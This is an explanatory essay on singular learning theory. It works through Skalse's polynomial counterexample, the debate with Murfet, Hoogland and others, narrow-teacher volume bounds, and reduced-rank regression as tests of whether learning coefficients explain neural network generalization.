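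The sum rule applies to losses K1 and K2 that depend on separate weights. If K1 + K2 is below ε, then both losses are below ε, and if both losses are below ε/2, then K1 + K2 is below ε. The combined volume therefore lies between V1(ε/2) × V2(ε/2) and V1(ε) × V2(ε). Both bounds shrink as ε^(λ1 + λ2), so the learning coefficients add. The powers of the logarithm add too, so m − 1 for the total is (m1 − 1) + (m2 − 1).

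A coefficient that has to be 1 also contributes 1/2 to λ. None of its weights can be zero, so a small change to any of them changes the product in proportion, and the loss behaves like a single square with m = 1. Each of the five coefficients therefore contributes 1/2 for every candidate function.

| Solution | m − 1 from x⁴, x³, x², x and the constant | m | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 | 11 | 5/2 |
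| x³ | 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 + 4 | 10 | 5/2 |
| x² | 0 + 1 + 0 + 3 + 4 | 9 | 5/2 |
| x | 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 4 | 8 | 5/2 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 | 7 | 5/2 |

Skalse's argument from free directions fails because five weights that multiply to one have four free directions, as many as he gives the weights at x⁴. Any four can vary as long as the fifth compensates. At x⁴ the product has to be zero, and if θ11 is zero, the other four can vary. The extra room around x⁴ comes from points where several weights in the same product are zero at once, and it affects only m.

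Daniel Murfet wrote in his first comment under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that, without thinking about it more, he wasn't sure which solution had the lower coefficient. At the time, the example used the data point (0,0), and the simplest fit was the zero function. By the same rules, the zero function has λ = 5/2 and m = 11, the same as x⁴. Skalse then changed the data point to (1,1), and their discussion moved on to the general principle.

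The model's preference for x⁴ is still real. In the free energy, m appears in the term −(m − 1) log log n, so the free energy of x⁴ is lower than that of the constant function by 4 log log n, plus a bounded amount. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, the share of weight space that puts every coefficient within 0.1 of its correct value is about 17 times as large for x⁴ as for the constant function. The ratio rises to about 51 with a tolerance of 0.01, and to about 790 with a tolerance of one millionth.

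This model need not generalize worse than a simple model with no extra parameters, although Skalse also says we should expect it to. An ordinary polynomial with five weights also has λ = 5/2, so the Bayes generalization error is 2.5/n to leading order in both models. With weights between −2 and 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the constant function takes up about 17 times as large a share of weight space in the 15-weight model as in the ordinary polynomial. This is because products of several weights are often close to zero, which makes unwanted terms easy to remove. The numbers depend on the range of the weights, but they show that a model can favour x⁴ over the constant function and still learn the constant function better than the ordinary polynomial does.

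### A version in which λ does favour x⁴

Powers work where products fail. Consider the model

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2³x³ + θ3⁵x² + θ4⁷x + θ5⁹.

The powers are odd, so each coefficient can be positive or negative, and each polynomial comes from exactly one setting of the weights. The model is singular only because the loss is very flat where a weight is zero. For example, θ5⁹ is below 0.001 whenever θ5 is between 0 and about 0.46.

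If a coefficient θ^p has to be zero, its squared error is below ε when θ is within ε^(1/(2p)) of zero, so it contributes 1/(2p) to λ. If it has to be 1, it contributes the usual 1/2. By the sum rule,

λ for x⁴ = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/18 ≈ 0.894,

λ for the constant 1 = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/2 ≈ 1.338.

λ is 1/2 for the constant function and 1/18 for x⁴, a difference of 4/9. For the other three functions, λ lies between these values and rises as the degree falls. All five functions have m = 1. The next table shows the ratio of the share for x⁴ to the share for the constant function, again with weights between −2 and 2.

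| Tolerance on each coefficient | Skalse's model | Model with powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 4,200 |
| 0.000001 | 790 | 1,900,000 |

A difference in λ has a much stronger effect than a difference in m, which changes only the power of a logarithm.

If we reverse the order of the powers, so that x⁴ gets θ1⁹ and the constant term gets θ5, the two values of λ swap, even though both models can express the same polynomials. This supports Skalse's remark that it is a "type error" to describe a function as having a low λ, because the learning coefficient depends on how a particular model represents the function.

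Watanabe's error formula is still correct in the model with powers. It gives an error of about 0.89/n if the truth is x⁴ and 1.34/n if the truth is the constant function, so the model learns x⁴ from fewer examples. Skalse calls this kind of guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the results are good relative to the learner's own prior. The guarantee is useful only if that prior suits the problems we want to solve.

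This example doesn't help us choose between λ and coarse volume, because both explanations predict that the model prefers x⁴. Even at a tolerance of 0.1, x⁴ has 70 times the volume of the constant function, so the function prior favours it too. The example does show that a singular model with a smooth loss can have a bad bias, so those properties can't be the reason that neural networks have a good one.

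### Do the most singular points win?

Skalse also doubts that the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss meet, dominate the posterior. Supporters of the theory hope to understand a network by examining a small number of these points. His counterexample has two weights, x and y, and the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. The axes meet at the origin, but a random walk among the near-solutions spends most of its time elsewhere. Watanabe's theorems don't cover this loss because it has sharp corners, but networks with ReLU units have corners too.

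If the weights are uniform on the square [−1,1]², about 10% of the near-solutions for Skalse's loss have both weights within 0.1 of zero, at any small tolerance ε. For the smooth loss x²y², which is zero on the same two lines, the share is 18% at ε = 0.0001 and 55% at ε = 0.00000001. The theory is therefore right that the volume increasingly concentrates near the central point when the loss is smooth, but this happens very slowly. The share reaches 90% only at ε of about 10^(−39), which corresponds to 10^39 examples.

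This is because λ is 1/2 everywhere on the cross and only m is higher at the centre. In Skalse's polynomial model, λ is also the same at every solution for a given function. The volume concentrates faster when λ is lower at a special point than at the points around it.

### Does the theory ignore the parameter-function map?

Skalse argues that to understand how a model generalizes, we have to understand its inductive bias, meaning which functions it favours among those that fit the data. In a Bayesian model, the prior over the weights and the parameter-function map determine this bias. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so Skalse concludes that it can't explain generalization.

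Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the third step. The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map from weights to predictions, so the theory does take the map into account. He also found the example confusing, since the theory picks out a complex function there precisely because the map is complicated.

Foré is right about λ. In the model with powers, changing only the map reversed the order of the solutions. The prior has less influence, because any smooth prior that is positive everywhere gives the same λ. But Skalse's argument still works if we state its third step more carefully: the theorems hold for both good and bad maps, so we can't use them alone to determine which kind a neural network has.

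Foré considers the λ/n formula a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning. He compares it with the VC dimension, a classical measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension depends only on the class and gives a worst-case guarantee, whereas λ depends on the whole learning problem and describes the average case. Foré suggested that Skalse retitle his post to say that the theory doesn't currently provide what deep learning researchers are interested in.

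Skalse thinks an answer for large amounts of data is not very interesting, because classical theory already guarantees that any learner with a finite VC dimension will generalize with enough data. When another commenter objected that networks perform far better than the classical bounds guarantee, Skalse said he meant only the case with enough data to overwhelm the inductive bias. This understates the value of λ/n, which gives the size of the error as well as its limit, and in Skalse's own model correctly treats 15 weights as if they were five. But it doesn't address his main question, which is why networks do well on limited data.

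His own answer is that random weights favour simple functions and that SGD samples roughly at random from the weights that fit the training data. He grants that we could repair the singular account by assuming that the map favours simple functions and that regions with low λ usually correspond to them. He thinks that both assumptions are probably true and that they make the rest of the theory unnecessary. One could reply that λ could still help to estimate how much weight space a function occupies. The coding-theorem bound limits only the share of complex functions, so something else has to explain why particular simple functions get a large share.

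### Murfet's two questions

Murfet accepted most of the criticism. He took it to be about the second of his two questions, why neural networks in particular generalize, and not the first, how any overparameterized model can generalize. Even his answer to the first question depends on how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD.

In Skalse's model, the classical penalty of (d/2) log n counts all 15 weights, while the correct penalty of (5/2) log n counts only five. The extra weights therefore need not hurt, which addresses the first question. But this doesn't show whether the five effective parameters favour sensible functions.

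Murfet said that any answer to the second question needs something specific to neural networks. At the time, the theory had exact results for only a few kinds of network, such as small tanh networks and networks without nonlinear units. It also had some bounds for shallow ReLU networks. He said the theory doesn't explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

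His reduction of this question to one about λ rests on a formula for the error. If we draw a single set of weights from the posterior instead of averaging over all of them, the expected error is roughly

L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where L0 is the loss at the best weights and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. Strictly, then, L0 and ν have to be low as well as λ. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial. He still expects faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

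On complexity, Murfet replied that λ was only ever meant to measure how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution, not how simple a function is in itself. Skalse said that this was exactly the point of his example. They found that they had no technical disagreement. Skalse wrote that he could not have described his criticism better than Murfet had, and he added a note to the post directing readers to their exchange.

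Another commenter asked why the example should count against the theory, since if neural networks learn functions with low λ, singular learning theory describes them better than a theory based on short programs does. Skalse answered that networks typically learn functions with short descriptions, since otherwise they wouldn't generalize. This answer depends on the functions we want to learn usually having short descriptions, which Skalse acknowledges is an empirical claim that mathematics can't establish. Neither the answer nor the polynomial example shows whether low λ and short descriptions are correlated in real networks.

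### Symmetries and universality

Jesse Hoogland called the example pathological because its symmetries are generic, meaning they exist at every setting of the weights. For example, doubling θ2 and halving θ3 always leaves the function unchanged. He had argued in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* that the interesting symmetries of neural networks exist only at some settings, and that a network can gain or lose them during training.

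He gave the example of a ReLU network with one input. The graph of its output is a chain of straight segments, and the weights determine where the segments meet. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, until it reaches the next joint. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves the weights more freedom. Another commenter made a similar argument about a network with more neurons than it needs. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that it depends on how the weights represent the functions.

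Hoogland's diagnosis fits Skalse's original model fairly well. The rescaling symmetries lower λ by the same amount for every function, from 15/2 to 5/2. They don't account for the differences in m, which come from points where several weights are zero. The diagnosis doesn't apply to the model with powers, which has no symmetries because each polynomial corresponds to exactly one setting of the weights.

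Hoogland also proposed comparing each λ with the highest λ in the same class of models. A designer can raise or lower every λ by adding generic symmetries, so he considers only the relative values informative. He compared this with program length, which depends on the programming language only up to a constant that is the same for every function, and conjectured that something similar holds for learning coefficients in different classes of models.

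The highest λ in the model with powers is 5/2, for polynomials with no zero coefficients. Subtracting 5/2 from every value still leaves x⁴ below the constant function, so using relative values doesn't change the ranking. In the model with the powers reversed, the two functions rank the other way, so no general law can preserve the ranking across all classes of models. A weaker law might only limit how far λ can differ between two classes, but Skalse noted that this would be trivial, since λ has a minimum and a maximum in each class.

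Hoogland's more ambitious idea is universality, a term from physics. Near a phase transition, materials with different microscopic details can behave alike, and their symmetries determine which behaviour they share. He suggested that most details of a network's design may likewise not affect what it learns. He accepted that the parameter-function map determines the symmetries, but worried that studying the whole map would distract researchers from the few features that matter.

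Skalse replied that fully connected and convolutional networks generalize in noticeably different ways, as do transformers and the older LSTM design. He attributes these differences to their parameter-function maps. Universality could still hold within each family, or for networks that are large enough. For now, universality is a proposal about which features of the map matter, and its supporters would need to identify those features before it could explain anything.

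Liam Carroll also considered the example pathological and expected λ and description length to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse agreed that his example was artificial and that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he objected that this correlation is an additional fact about networks that does not follow from Watanabe's theorems.

### What supporters claimed, and what they claim now

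Skalse was partly reacting to how people had presented the theory. Carroll's introduction was titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, and Hoogland's included a chain of equivalences from complex singularities to fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization. In the model with powers, the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions fails. The last step holds only if the true function happens to be one for which the model has a low λ.

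Murfet said the chain was correct in context, and noted that Hoogland had listed many obstacles to applying the theory. But he agreed that Skalse's complaint about the messaging was fair, because he had met people, including some at a workshop in Berkeley, who believed the theory had answered the second question. He thought its value lay in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges during training, and Skalse expected it to be useful there too.

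Carroll thought Skalse should have called the post a criticism of the theory's proponents. Watanabe states his theorems precisely and makes no claims in them about deep learning in practice. Skalse agreed, and said he was disputing how much we can learn about deep learning from the theorems.

Supporters have since put the claim more carefully. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, said that the theory "solves in quotes" the problem of generalization for Bayesian learners when the new data come from the same source as the training data. He said "in quotes" because of the conditions about large n. He also acknowledged that replacing SGD with Bayesian learning leaves a gap that researchers have to check by experiment.

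In the same talk, Hoogland offered a deeper explanation, which is that networks generalize because they learn algorithms of low complexity, and that λ measures this complexity much as program length does. This goes beyond Watanabe's theorems and is the link that Skalse says needs a separate argument. Hoogland's example is a ReLU neuron that never switches on. The weights on its output can then take any value, so an unused part of the network makes the loss flatter. That is a good reason to expect λ to fall when a network uses fewer of its parts, but it doesn't establish a general connection with program length.

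The question came up again in 2026, in a discussion of the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A commenter asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why SGD generalizes in overparameterized networks. Murfet said it hadn't. He wrote that the theory shows that very large Bayesian models need not generalize poorly, but that showing good generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens. He does expect posterior probabilities to turn out to describe much of what SGD does. Lucius Bushnaq added that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions over others, but not why those preferences are good.

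A more sceptical commenter objected that the theory studies the limit of infinite data, which is the opposite of the overparameterized case. Murfet answered that approximations of this kind are highly successful across applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show where they hold. The sceptic guessed in reply that networks usually generalize well before there is enough data for the theory's leading terms to dominate, and added that experiments are not the only test, because theorists can work out some cases on paper.

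For Skalse's polynomial with 50,000 examples, the λ log n terms for x⁴ and the constant function cancel, and the log log n terms alone would make x⁴ about 13,700 times as probable as the constant. A direct calculation, with weights between −2 and 2 and a tolerance of 1/√n on each coefficient, gives a factor of about 70. The difference comes from the bounded term, which the usual formula leaves unspecified.

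Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formula requires the singularity to be exact, and small imperfections in the architecture or the data can spoil it however large n becomes. In the model with powers, for example, suppose we change the constant term from θ5⁹ to θ5⁹ + 0.001θ5. The loss is no longer flat to high order at θ5 = 0, so λ for x⁴ rises to 1.338, the same as for the constant function. But the extra term becomes important only when the tolerance on the coefficient falls to about 0.0004, which takes roughly six million examples. With much less data, the model behaves almost as if λ still differed by 4/9 between the two functions, although the exact values are now equal.

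## A wide network learning from a narrow one

Suppose a narrow neural network, the teacher, labels the training data, and a wider network of the same depth, the student, learns from the labels. The student has more neurons than it needs, and the weights of a spare neuron can vary somewhat without changing the network's output. Both explanations predict, for much the same reason, that this freedom helps the student generalize well. This case therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, but it lets us compare what we count under each one in the same network.

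### The spare neuron

A commenter put the singular version of the argument to Skalse using a teacher with three hidden neurons and a student with four. The simplest such student has one input, one output and tanh units:

f(x) = a1 tanh(b1x) + a2 tanh(b2x) + a3 tanh(b3x) + a4 tanh(b4x).

The teacher has only three of these terms. Apart from reordering neurons and flipping signs, the student can match it exactly in three ways. It can set a4 to zero and leave b4 free, or set b4 to zero and leave a4 free, because tanh(0) = 0. Neuron 4 can also copy neuron 3, with b4 = b3, and the two can split the teacher's output weight in any proportion. Each way gives a continuous line of perfect solutions. If the teacher needed all four neurons, the perfect solutions would be isolated points and λ would be half the number of weights, which is 4.

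With a4 at zero and b4 at some ordinary value, seven weights affect the loss and the eighth doesn't. The loss behaves like a sum of seven squares, so λ is 3.5. Setting b4 to zero gives the same λ.

Copying gives a lower λ. The total of a3 and a4 has to be right, and so does the average of b3 and b4, weighted by a3 and a4. But b3 and b4 can move apart without changing this average, and then their errors cancel to first order. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the gap, so the loss grows as the fourth power of the gap, which adds only 1/4 to λ. The six ordinary squares add 3, so λ = 3.25.

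Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a general formula for networks with one hidden layer. It is only an upper bound in general, but for tanh units and a single input it agrees with exact values from earlier work. For the student with four neurons, the formula gives these values:

| Neurons the teacher needs | λ of the student |
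|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 0 (the output is always zero) | 1 |

So λ falls as the teacher gets narrower, and the Bayes generalization error, λ/n, falls with it.

The effect is much larger in wide students. A student with 100 hidden neurons has 200 weights, and a teacher that needed all of them would give λ = 100. A three-neuron teacher gives λ of about 7.9. Kurumadani explains the formula by analogy with shopping. The three live neurons contribute 3 to λ. Each of the 97 spare neurons is a coin, and the items for sale cost 1, 3, 5 and so on, because tanh(x) expands into odd powers of x. Each item bought adds 1/2 to λ. The 97 coins buy the first nine items, which cost 81, and 16/19 of the tenth. The first k items cost k² coins in total, so λ grows only as half the square root of the number of spare neurons.

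### The joint that slides

Hoogland makes the same argument for ReLU units, using the picture of a sliding breakpoint. A unit with one input contributes a × max(0, bx + s) to the output. The graph of the output bends at x = −s/b, and the weights a and b together determine how sharply. The unit has three weights, but doubling b and s and halving a leaves the output unchanged, so only the bend's position and sharpness matter. If the target function has a bend there, the data determine both, and the unit adds 1 to λ. If the target is straight there, the sharpness must be zero but the position is free, and the unit adds only 1/2.

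With a single hidden layer and a = 0, the joint can even move past neighbouring joints, because the unit adds nothing to the output no matter where it bends.

A spare ReLU neuron can also be off for every input. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and b and s are uniform over the same range. A quarter of the possible settings of b and s then turn the unit off for all inputs. With the unit off, the output weight a can take any value too, and the unit adds nothing to λ. A ReLU student can therefore have the same λ as its teacher however many spare neurons it has. (Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover ReLU units, but here we can compare the volumes directly.) The extra width then affects only the volume constant, which each spare neuron reduces by at most a factor of about four.

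### Choosing from a list of 1/p networks

The volume version generalizes the earlier counting argument for guess-and-check with Boolean functions. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) defines p as the probability that a student with randomly drawn weights computes the teacher's function. Guess-and-check takes at most 1/p draws on average, so it is like choosing from a list of 1/p networks that we wrote down before seeing any examples.

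The chance that the list contains a network that fits n examples but is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs is at most e^(−εn)/p, which is below δ once

n = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

This is the classical result for choosing from a finite list of hypotheses. The student may be able to compute far more than 1/p functions, but the search never tries most of them.

If p = 2^(−100), the error is 5% and the failure probability is 1%, the numerator is 69.3 + 4.6, so about 1,480 examples are enough. Each time p is halved, only about 14 more are needed. The search would take around 10^30 guesses, so this is a result about volumes, not a practical method.

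This argument has a small gap, because a list of 1/p networks has only about a 63% chance of containing a match, so the search may run past its end. To be 99.5% sure of a match, we need a list 5.3 times as long. Allowing another 0.5% chance that a bad network survives brings the number of examples needed to about 1,530. Buzaglo and colleagues' published lemma uses rounder constants and gives about 1,705.

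Their lemma applies to a single network drawn from the posterior, while the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used limits the average error over the whole posterior. The lemma also proves the volume hypothesis whenever p is large enough. With p = 2^(−100) and 5,000 examples, networks with an error of 5% or more almost certainly make up less than two parts in ten trillion of the volume of weights that fit the examples.

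### How large is p?

Buzaglo and colleagues then derive a lower bound on p under fairly strong assumptions. The labels are binary, and the teacher predicts all of them correctly. The teacher and student have the same depth. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero, and the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are.

The proof counts the weights that must take particular values. In the student with four neurons, a draw computes the teacher's function if six weights match the teacher's and the spare neuron's output weight is zero. The eighth weight can be anything, so p is at least Q^(−7). With 16 possible values per weight, this is 2^(−28), and the lemma gives a bound of about 700 examples at the same error and failure rates.

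In deeper networks, every neuron that copies a teacher neuron must give zero weight to every spare neuron in the layer before it. The number of weights that must take particular values therefore grows with the teacher's width times the student's width. This number is smaller if each neuron also has its own multiplier, as in several common designs. Setting a spare neuron's multiplier and constant to zero makes its output zero, so each neuron in the student adds at most two weights to the number.

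Suppose the input has 100 numbers, the teacher has three hidden layers of ten neurons, and the student has three of 1,000. With four possible values per weight, the lemma gives these sample sizes for 5% error and 1% failure:

| What we count | Weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the teacher | 1,241 | 35,000 |
| Student with a multiplier on each neuron | 7,212 | 200,000 |
| Plain student | 22,031 | 610,000 |
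| Every weight in the plain student | 2,104,001 | 58 million |

The student needs somewhat more examples than a network of the teacher's size would, but far fewer than you would expect from its own size.

Buzaglo and colleagues ask how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to explain the accuracy of real image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet18, a standard network, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. For the larger ResNet50, it could have a twentieth as many channels per layer and about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and the figures are only rough because ImageNet has a thousand classes and the theorem covers two.

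Real weights are close to continuous, and with continuous weights the probability of an exact match is zero. For a network with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues therefore assume a margin instead of a grid of values, meaning that no training example lies too close to a point where a teacher neuron or the final answer changes sign. The student's weights then only have to be close to the teacher's. With Gaussian data, however, they found margins so small, near the limit of numerical precision, that the bound was no better than the one for the grid.

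### Constructing at random

A uniform distribution over weights is very uneven over functions, because some functions are produced by many more weight settings than others. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with strings of bits in which a reader ignores everything after an end marker. A 20-bit description, including the marker, accounts for a fraction 2^(−20) of all strings, whether the strings are 100 bits long or a million, because the bits after the marker can take any value. If we allow only strings that finish exactly at the marker, every description has the same share, so short ones lose their advantage. Silencing a neuron works like writing the end marker early, because the neuron's other weights no longer affect the function.

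Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes the same point by distinguishing between constructing a function at random and picking one at random from a list of all functions. His theorem is about Boolean formulas built as random trees of AND and OR gates. If the target function has n inputs and needs L gates, a random tree computes it with probability at least about (8n)^(−L). The rest of his proof uses the counting argument above.

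For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each, Berchenko estimates that guess-and-check avoids overfitting if the target needs no more than roughly 350,000 gates. Including the constants that his estimate leaves out lowers the limit to about 79,000 gates, and that guarantees only that the result beats a coin toss. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy lowers the limit further, to about 5,900 gates.

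### What the two calculations count

With a silent spare neuron, λ is 7/2 and the lower limit on p is Q^(−7), and both numbers come from the same seven weights. On a grid of Q evenly spaced values, the loss stays below about 1/Q² if each of these weights is within one step of its correct value. When λ is 7/2, the volume V(ε) at ε = 1/Q² is Q^(−7), up to a constant. Counting exact matches on a grid is therefore much like measuring V(ε) at one tolerance, while λ describes how V(ε) changes as the tolerance shrinks.

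The two explanations differ on near-matches. When neuron 4 copies neuron 3, their input weights can differ by about √Q steps while the loss stays below 1/Q². This is why λ is 3.25 and the volume is nearer Q^(−6.5). None of these near-matching students computes exactly the teacher's function, so they don't count towards p, although many would label the data correctly.

The difference grows with width. For the tanh student with 100 neurons, Buzaglo and colleagues give a lower bound of Q^(−103), because they count only solutions in which each spare neuron contributes nothing on its own. The learning coefficient, λ = 7.9, corresponds to about Q^(−16), because it also counts solutions in which the spare neurons' small contributions nearly cancel. But Buzaglo and colleagues' bound holds for any number of examples n, while λ/n describes the error only when n is large, and Kurumadani's formula doesn't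 specify how large.

The two arguments are independent. Buzaglo and colleagues never use a learning coefficient or a smooth loss, and the formula for λ assumes almost nothing about the prior except that it is positive at the solutions. Both arguments assume a narrow teacher, and both describe random sampling. Whether SGD generalizes as well has to be tested by comparing it with guess-and-check on real images.

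### Does a narrow teacher assume the answer?

Skalse asked the commenter whether this simply assumes that the inductive bias of neural networks matches our prior about the world. The commenter replied that it instead assumes small networks are a good match for the process that generates real data. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if we also assume that neural networks give a large weight to functions that small networks can compute, which he thought would not be hard to justify.

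A few months later, Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of the addition. I think this settles more of the dispute than Skalse's question suggests, because the remaining assumption is about data and could easily have been false. For example, if the labels were coin flips, a teacher would typically need at least n bits' worth of weights to reproduce n of them. The best error bound the formula could then give is 69%, while guessing has an error of 50%.

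Skalse's side relies on the same kind of assumption. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which he co-wrote, warns that a bias towards simplicity probably hurts when the data are closer to random. It cites evidence that the functions that fit MNIST are much simpler than those that fit random data. *From SLT to AIT* has a similar condition for programs instead of networks: a standard error bound holds as long as a short enough program generated the data. Unlike the narrow-teacher theorem, that bound doesn't require the training and test inputs to come from the same source.

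The teacher's narrowness restricts the data. If its first hidden layer has 100 neurons and the input has 784 pixels, the image can change in at least 684 independent directions without affecting the label. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real datasets vary in relatively few directions, and that convolutional networks mostly avoid the problem because their inputs have only a few channels.

The assumption is hard to test directly because narrow networks are much harder to train than wide ones, so failing to find a narrow teacher doesn't show that none exists. An exact teacher may also not exist, since no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their result to teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At a tolerance ε of 5%, that factor is 400 instead of 20.

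## Products of matrices, where both quantities can be calculated

The narrow-teacher assumption is hard to check for real networks. If we remove the activation functions, the teacher's narrowness becomes the rank of a matrix, and we can calculate both the learning coefficient λ and the volumes.

A network with one hidden layer and no activation function multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, so the function it computes depends only on the product BA. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression.

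In a matrix of rank one, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns takes 2,000 numbers to describe instead of a million. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, but no fewer. The rank of the product BA can't exceed the width of the hidden layer, and low rank is the natural meaning of "simple" in this model.

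### A column times a row

The smallest interesting case is a 2×2 matrix written as a column (a, b) times a row (c, d). The model has four weights, and the matrix has the entries ac, ad, bc and bd. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in these entries.

If the target is the zero matrix, the loss is (a² + b²)(c² + d²). Suppose that (a, b) and (c, d) are independent and uniformly distributed over a disc of radius one. The two factors are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability that their product is below ε is exactly

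V(ε) = ε (1 + log 1/ε).

So λ = 1 and the multiplicity m is 2.

Suppose the target has rank one, with 0.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. At a perfect solution, we can stretch the column and shrink the row by the same factor without changing the matrix. Moving in the other three directions changes it, and the loss behaves like a sum of three squares, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. Murfet and colleagues call models of this kind minimally singular. For small ε, the volume is about 1.2 ε^(3/2).

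The simpler target, the zero matrix, is therefore also the more degenerate one, unlike in Skalse's polynomials. Its coarse volume is about 47 times that of the rank-one target at ε = 0.01, and about 870 times at ε = 0.0001. Both explanations predict that a Bayesian with this model will lean towards the simpler matrix.

The pattern holds for larger matrices. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) uses a formula that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005, in which λ and m depend on the target only through its rank. For a 5×5 target and a hidden layer of width five, half the number of weights is 25, but the formula gives λ = 9.5 for rank zero, 10.5 for rank one, 11.5 for rank two, 12 for rank three and 12.5 for ranks four and five.

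### A target that is almost zero

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns at right angles to each other. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. A pattern of strength 0.01 adds as much to the rank, and therefore to λ, as a pattern of strength 1. But a learner with little data can't distinguish a strength of 0.01 from zero.

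If we replace the 0.5 in the top left corner of the 2×2 target with s, the exact λ is 3/2 for any s above zero. The next table compares the volumes for s = 0.01 and for the zero matrix.

| Tolerance, ε | Zero target | Target with s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.79% | 0.75% |
| 0.0001 | 0.10% | 0.048% |
| 0.00001 | 0.013% | 0.0013% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0015% | 0.000039% |

At tolerances well above s² = 0.0001, the two targets have nearly the same volume. In the last step of the table, the volume for s = 0.01 falls by a factor of 32, as expected for an exponent of 3/2. In the step before, it falls faster, by a factor of 38. When all the weights are near zero, the loss is close to s², so that region no longer counts toward the volume once the tolerance falls below s².

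Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, the exact λ starts to apply only at around 10,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the learner behaves almost as if the target were zero. If s were 0.001, the exact λ would start to apply at around a million examples.

Watanabe and Amari studied this problem in 2002, long before the current dispute. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, they observed that the truth seldom lies exactly in a smaller model but is often close to one. They analysed the product of a single number a and a row of N numbers, and calculated the Bayes generalization error. They made the target's strength s proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so that the target stayed near the singularity as the data increased.

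In the usual convention, the coefficient of 1/n is 1/2 if the target is exactly zero and N/2 if it is far from zero. Watanabe and Amari, whose λ is twice as large, found that the coefficient changes continuously from the first value to the second as s√n grows. If N is 2, it slightly exceeds N/2 once s√n passes 2.8, so the singular model then does a little worse than ordinary regression. If N is 3, it exceeds N/2 only when s√n is between 3.8 and 6.8. If N is 4 or more, it always stays below N/2, so the singular model does better wherever the target lies.

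So a singularity can help even when the target is only near it, although λ at the target no longer gives the size of the benefit. Watanabe and Amari point out that if we write w for the product of a and the row, the model becomes ordinary regression with N weights. The two models can express the same functions and differ only in that multiplying by a puts more prior probability near w = 0. In this example, the singularity and the function prior are two descriptions of the same preference for w near 0.

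They warn that choosing between models by free energy can favor the zero model even when the larger model would predict better. If the target's strength shrinks as 1/√n, the evidence against the zero model stays roughly constant while the penalty on the larger model grows as log n. With enough data, we will therefore choose the zero model every time.

### What an estimate of λ measures

Researchers can estimate λ without knowing the target. Levine describes the usual method, which is to sample weights from a tempered posterior, in which the data count for less than normal. In Murfet and colleagues' analogy to temperature, a higher temperature lets the weights move further from the best solutions, and the average total loss rises by about λ for each unit of temperature.

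At the normal temperature, most sampled weights have an excess loss of around 1/n, so the estimate reflects how the volume changes at that tolerance. In the 2×2 model with s = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the method would give about 0.9, while the exact λ is 1.5. The estimate would describe this learner better than the exact value does, but it would not be the learning coefficient of the singularity.

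LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, call such a quantity the "learning capacity". They treat the sample size as an inverse temperature, and the learning capacity then corresponds to heat capacity. Its definition doesn't require the limit of infinite data.

A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* suspected that estimates of λ may not be close to the true value. We can check this in reduced-rank regression, where the true value is known. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329 for a model with three inputs, three hidden units and four outputs, whose exact λ is 6. That is fairly close, but the target had rank three, the highest this model can express. A harder test would use a target with several very small singular values.

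### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob uses examples like the near-zero target to make a general argument. He accepts that we can model training as Bayesian learning, but argues that real networks are far from the limit in which Watanabe's formula is exact.

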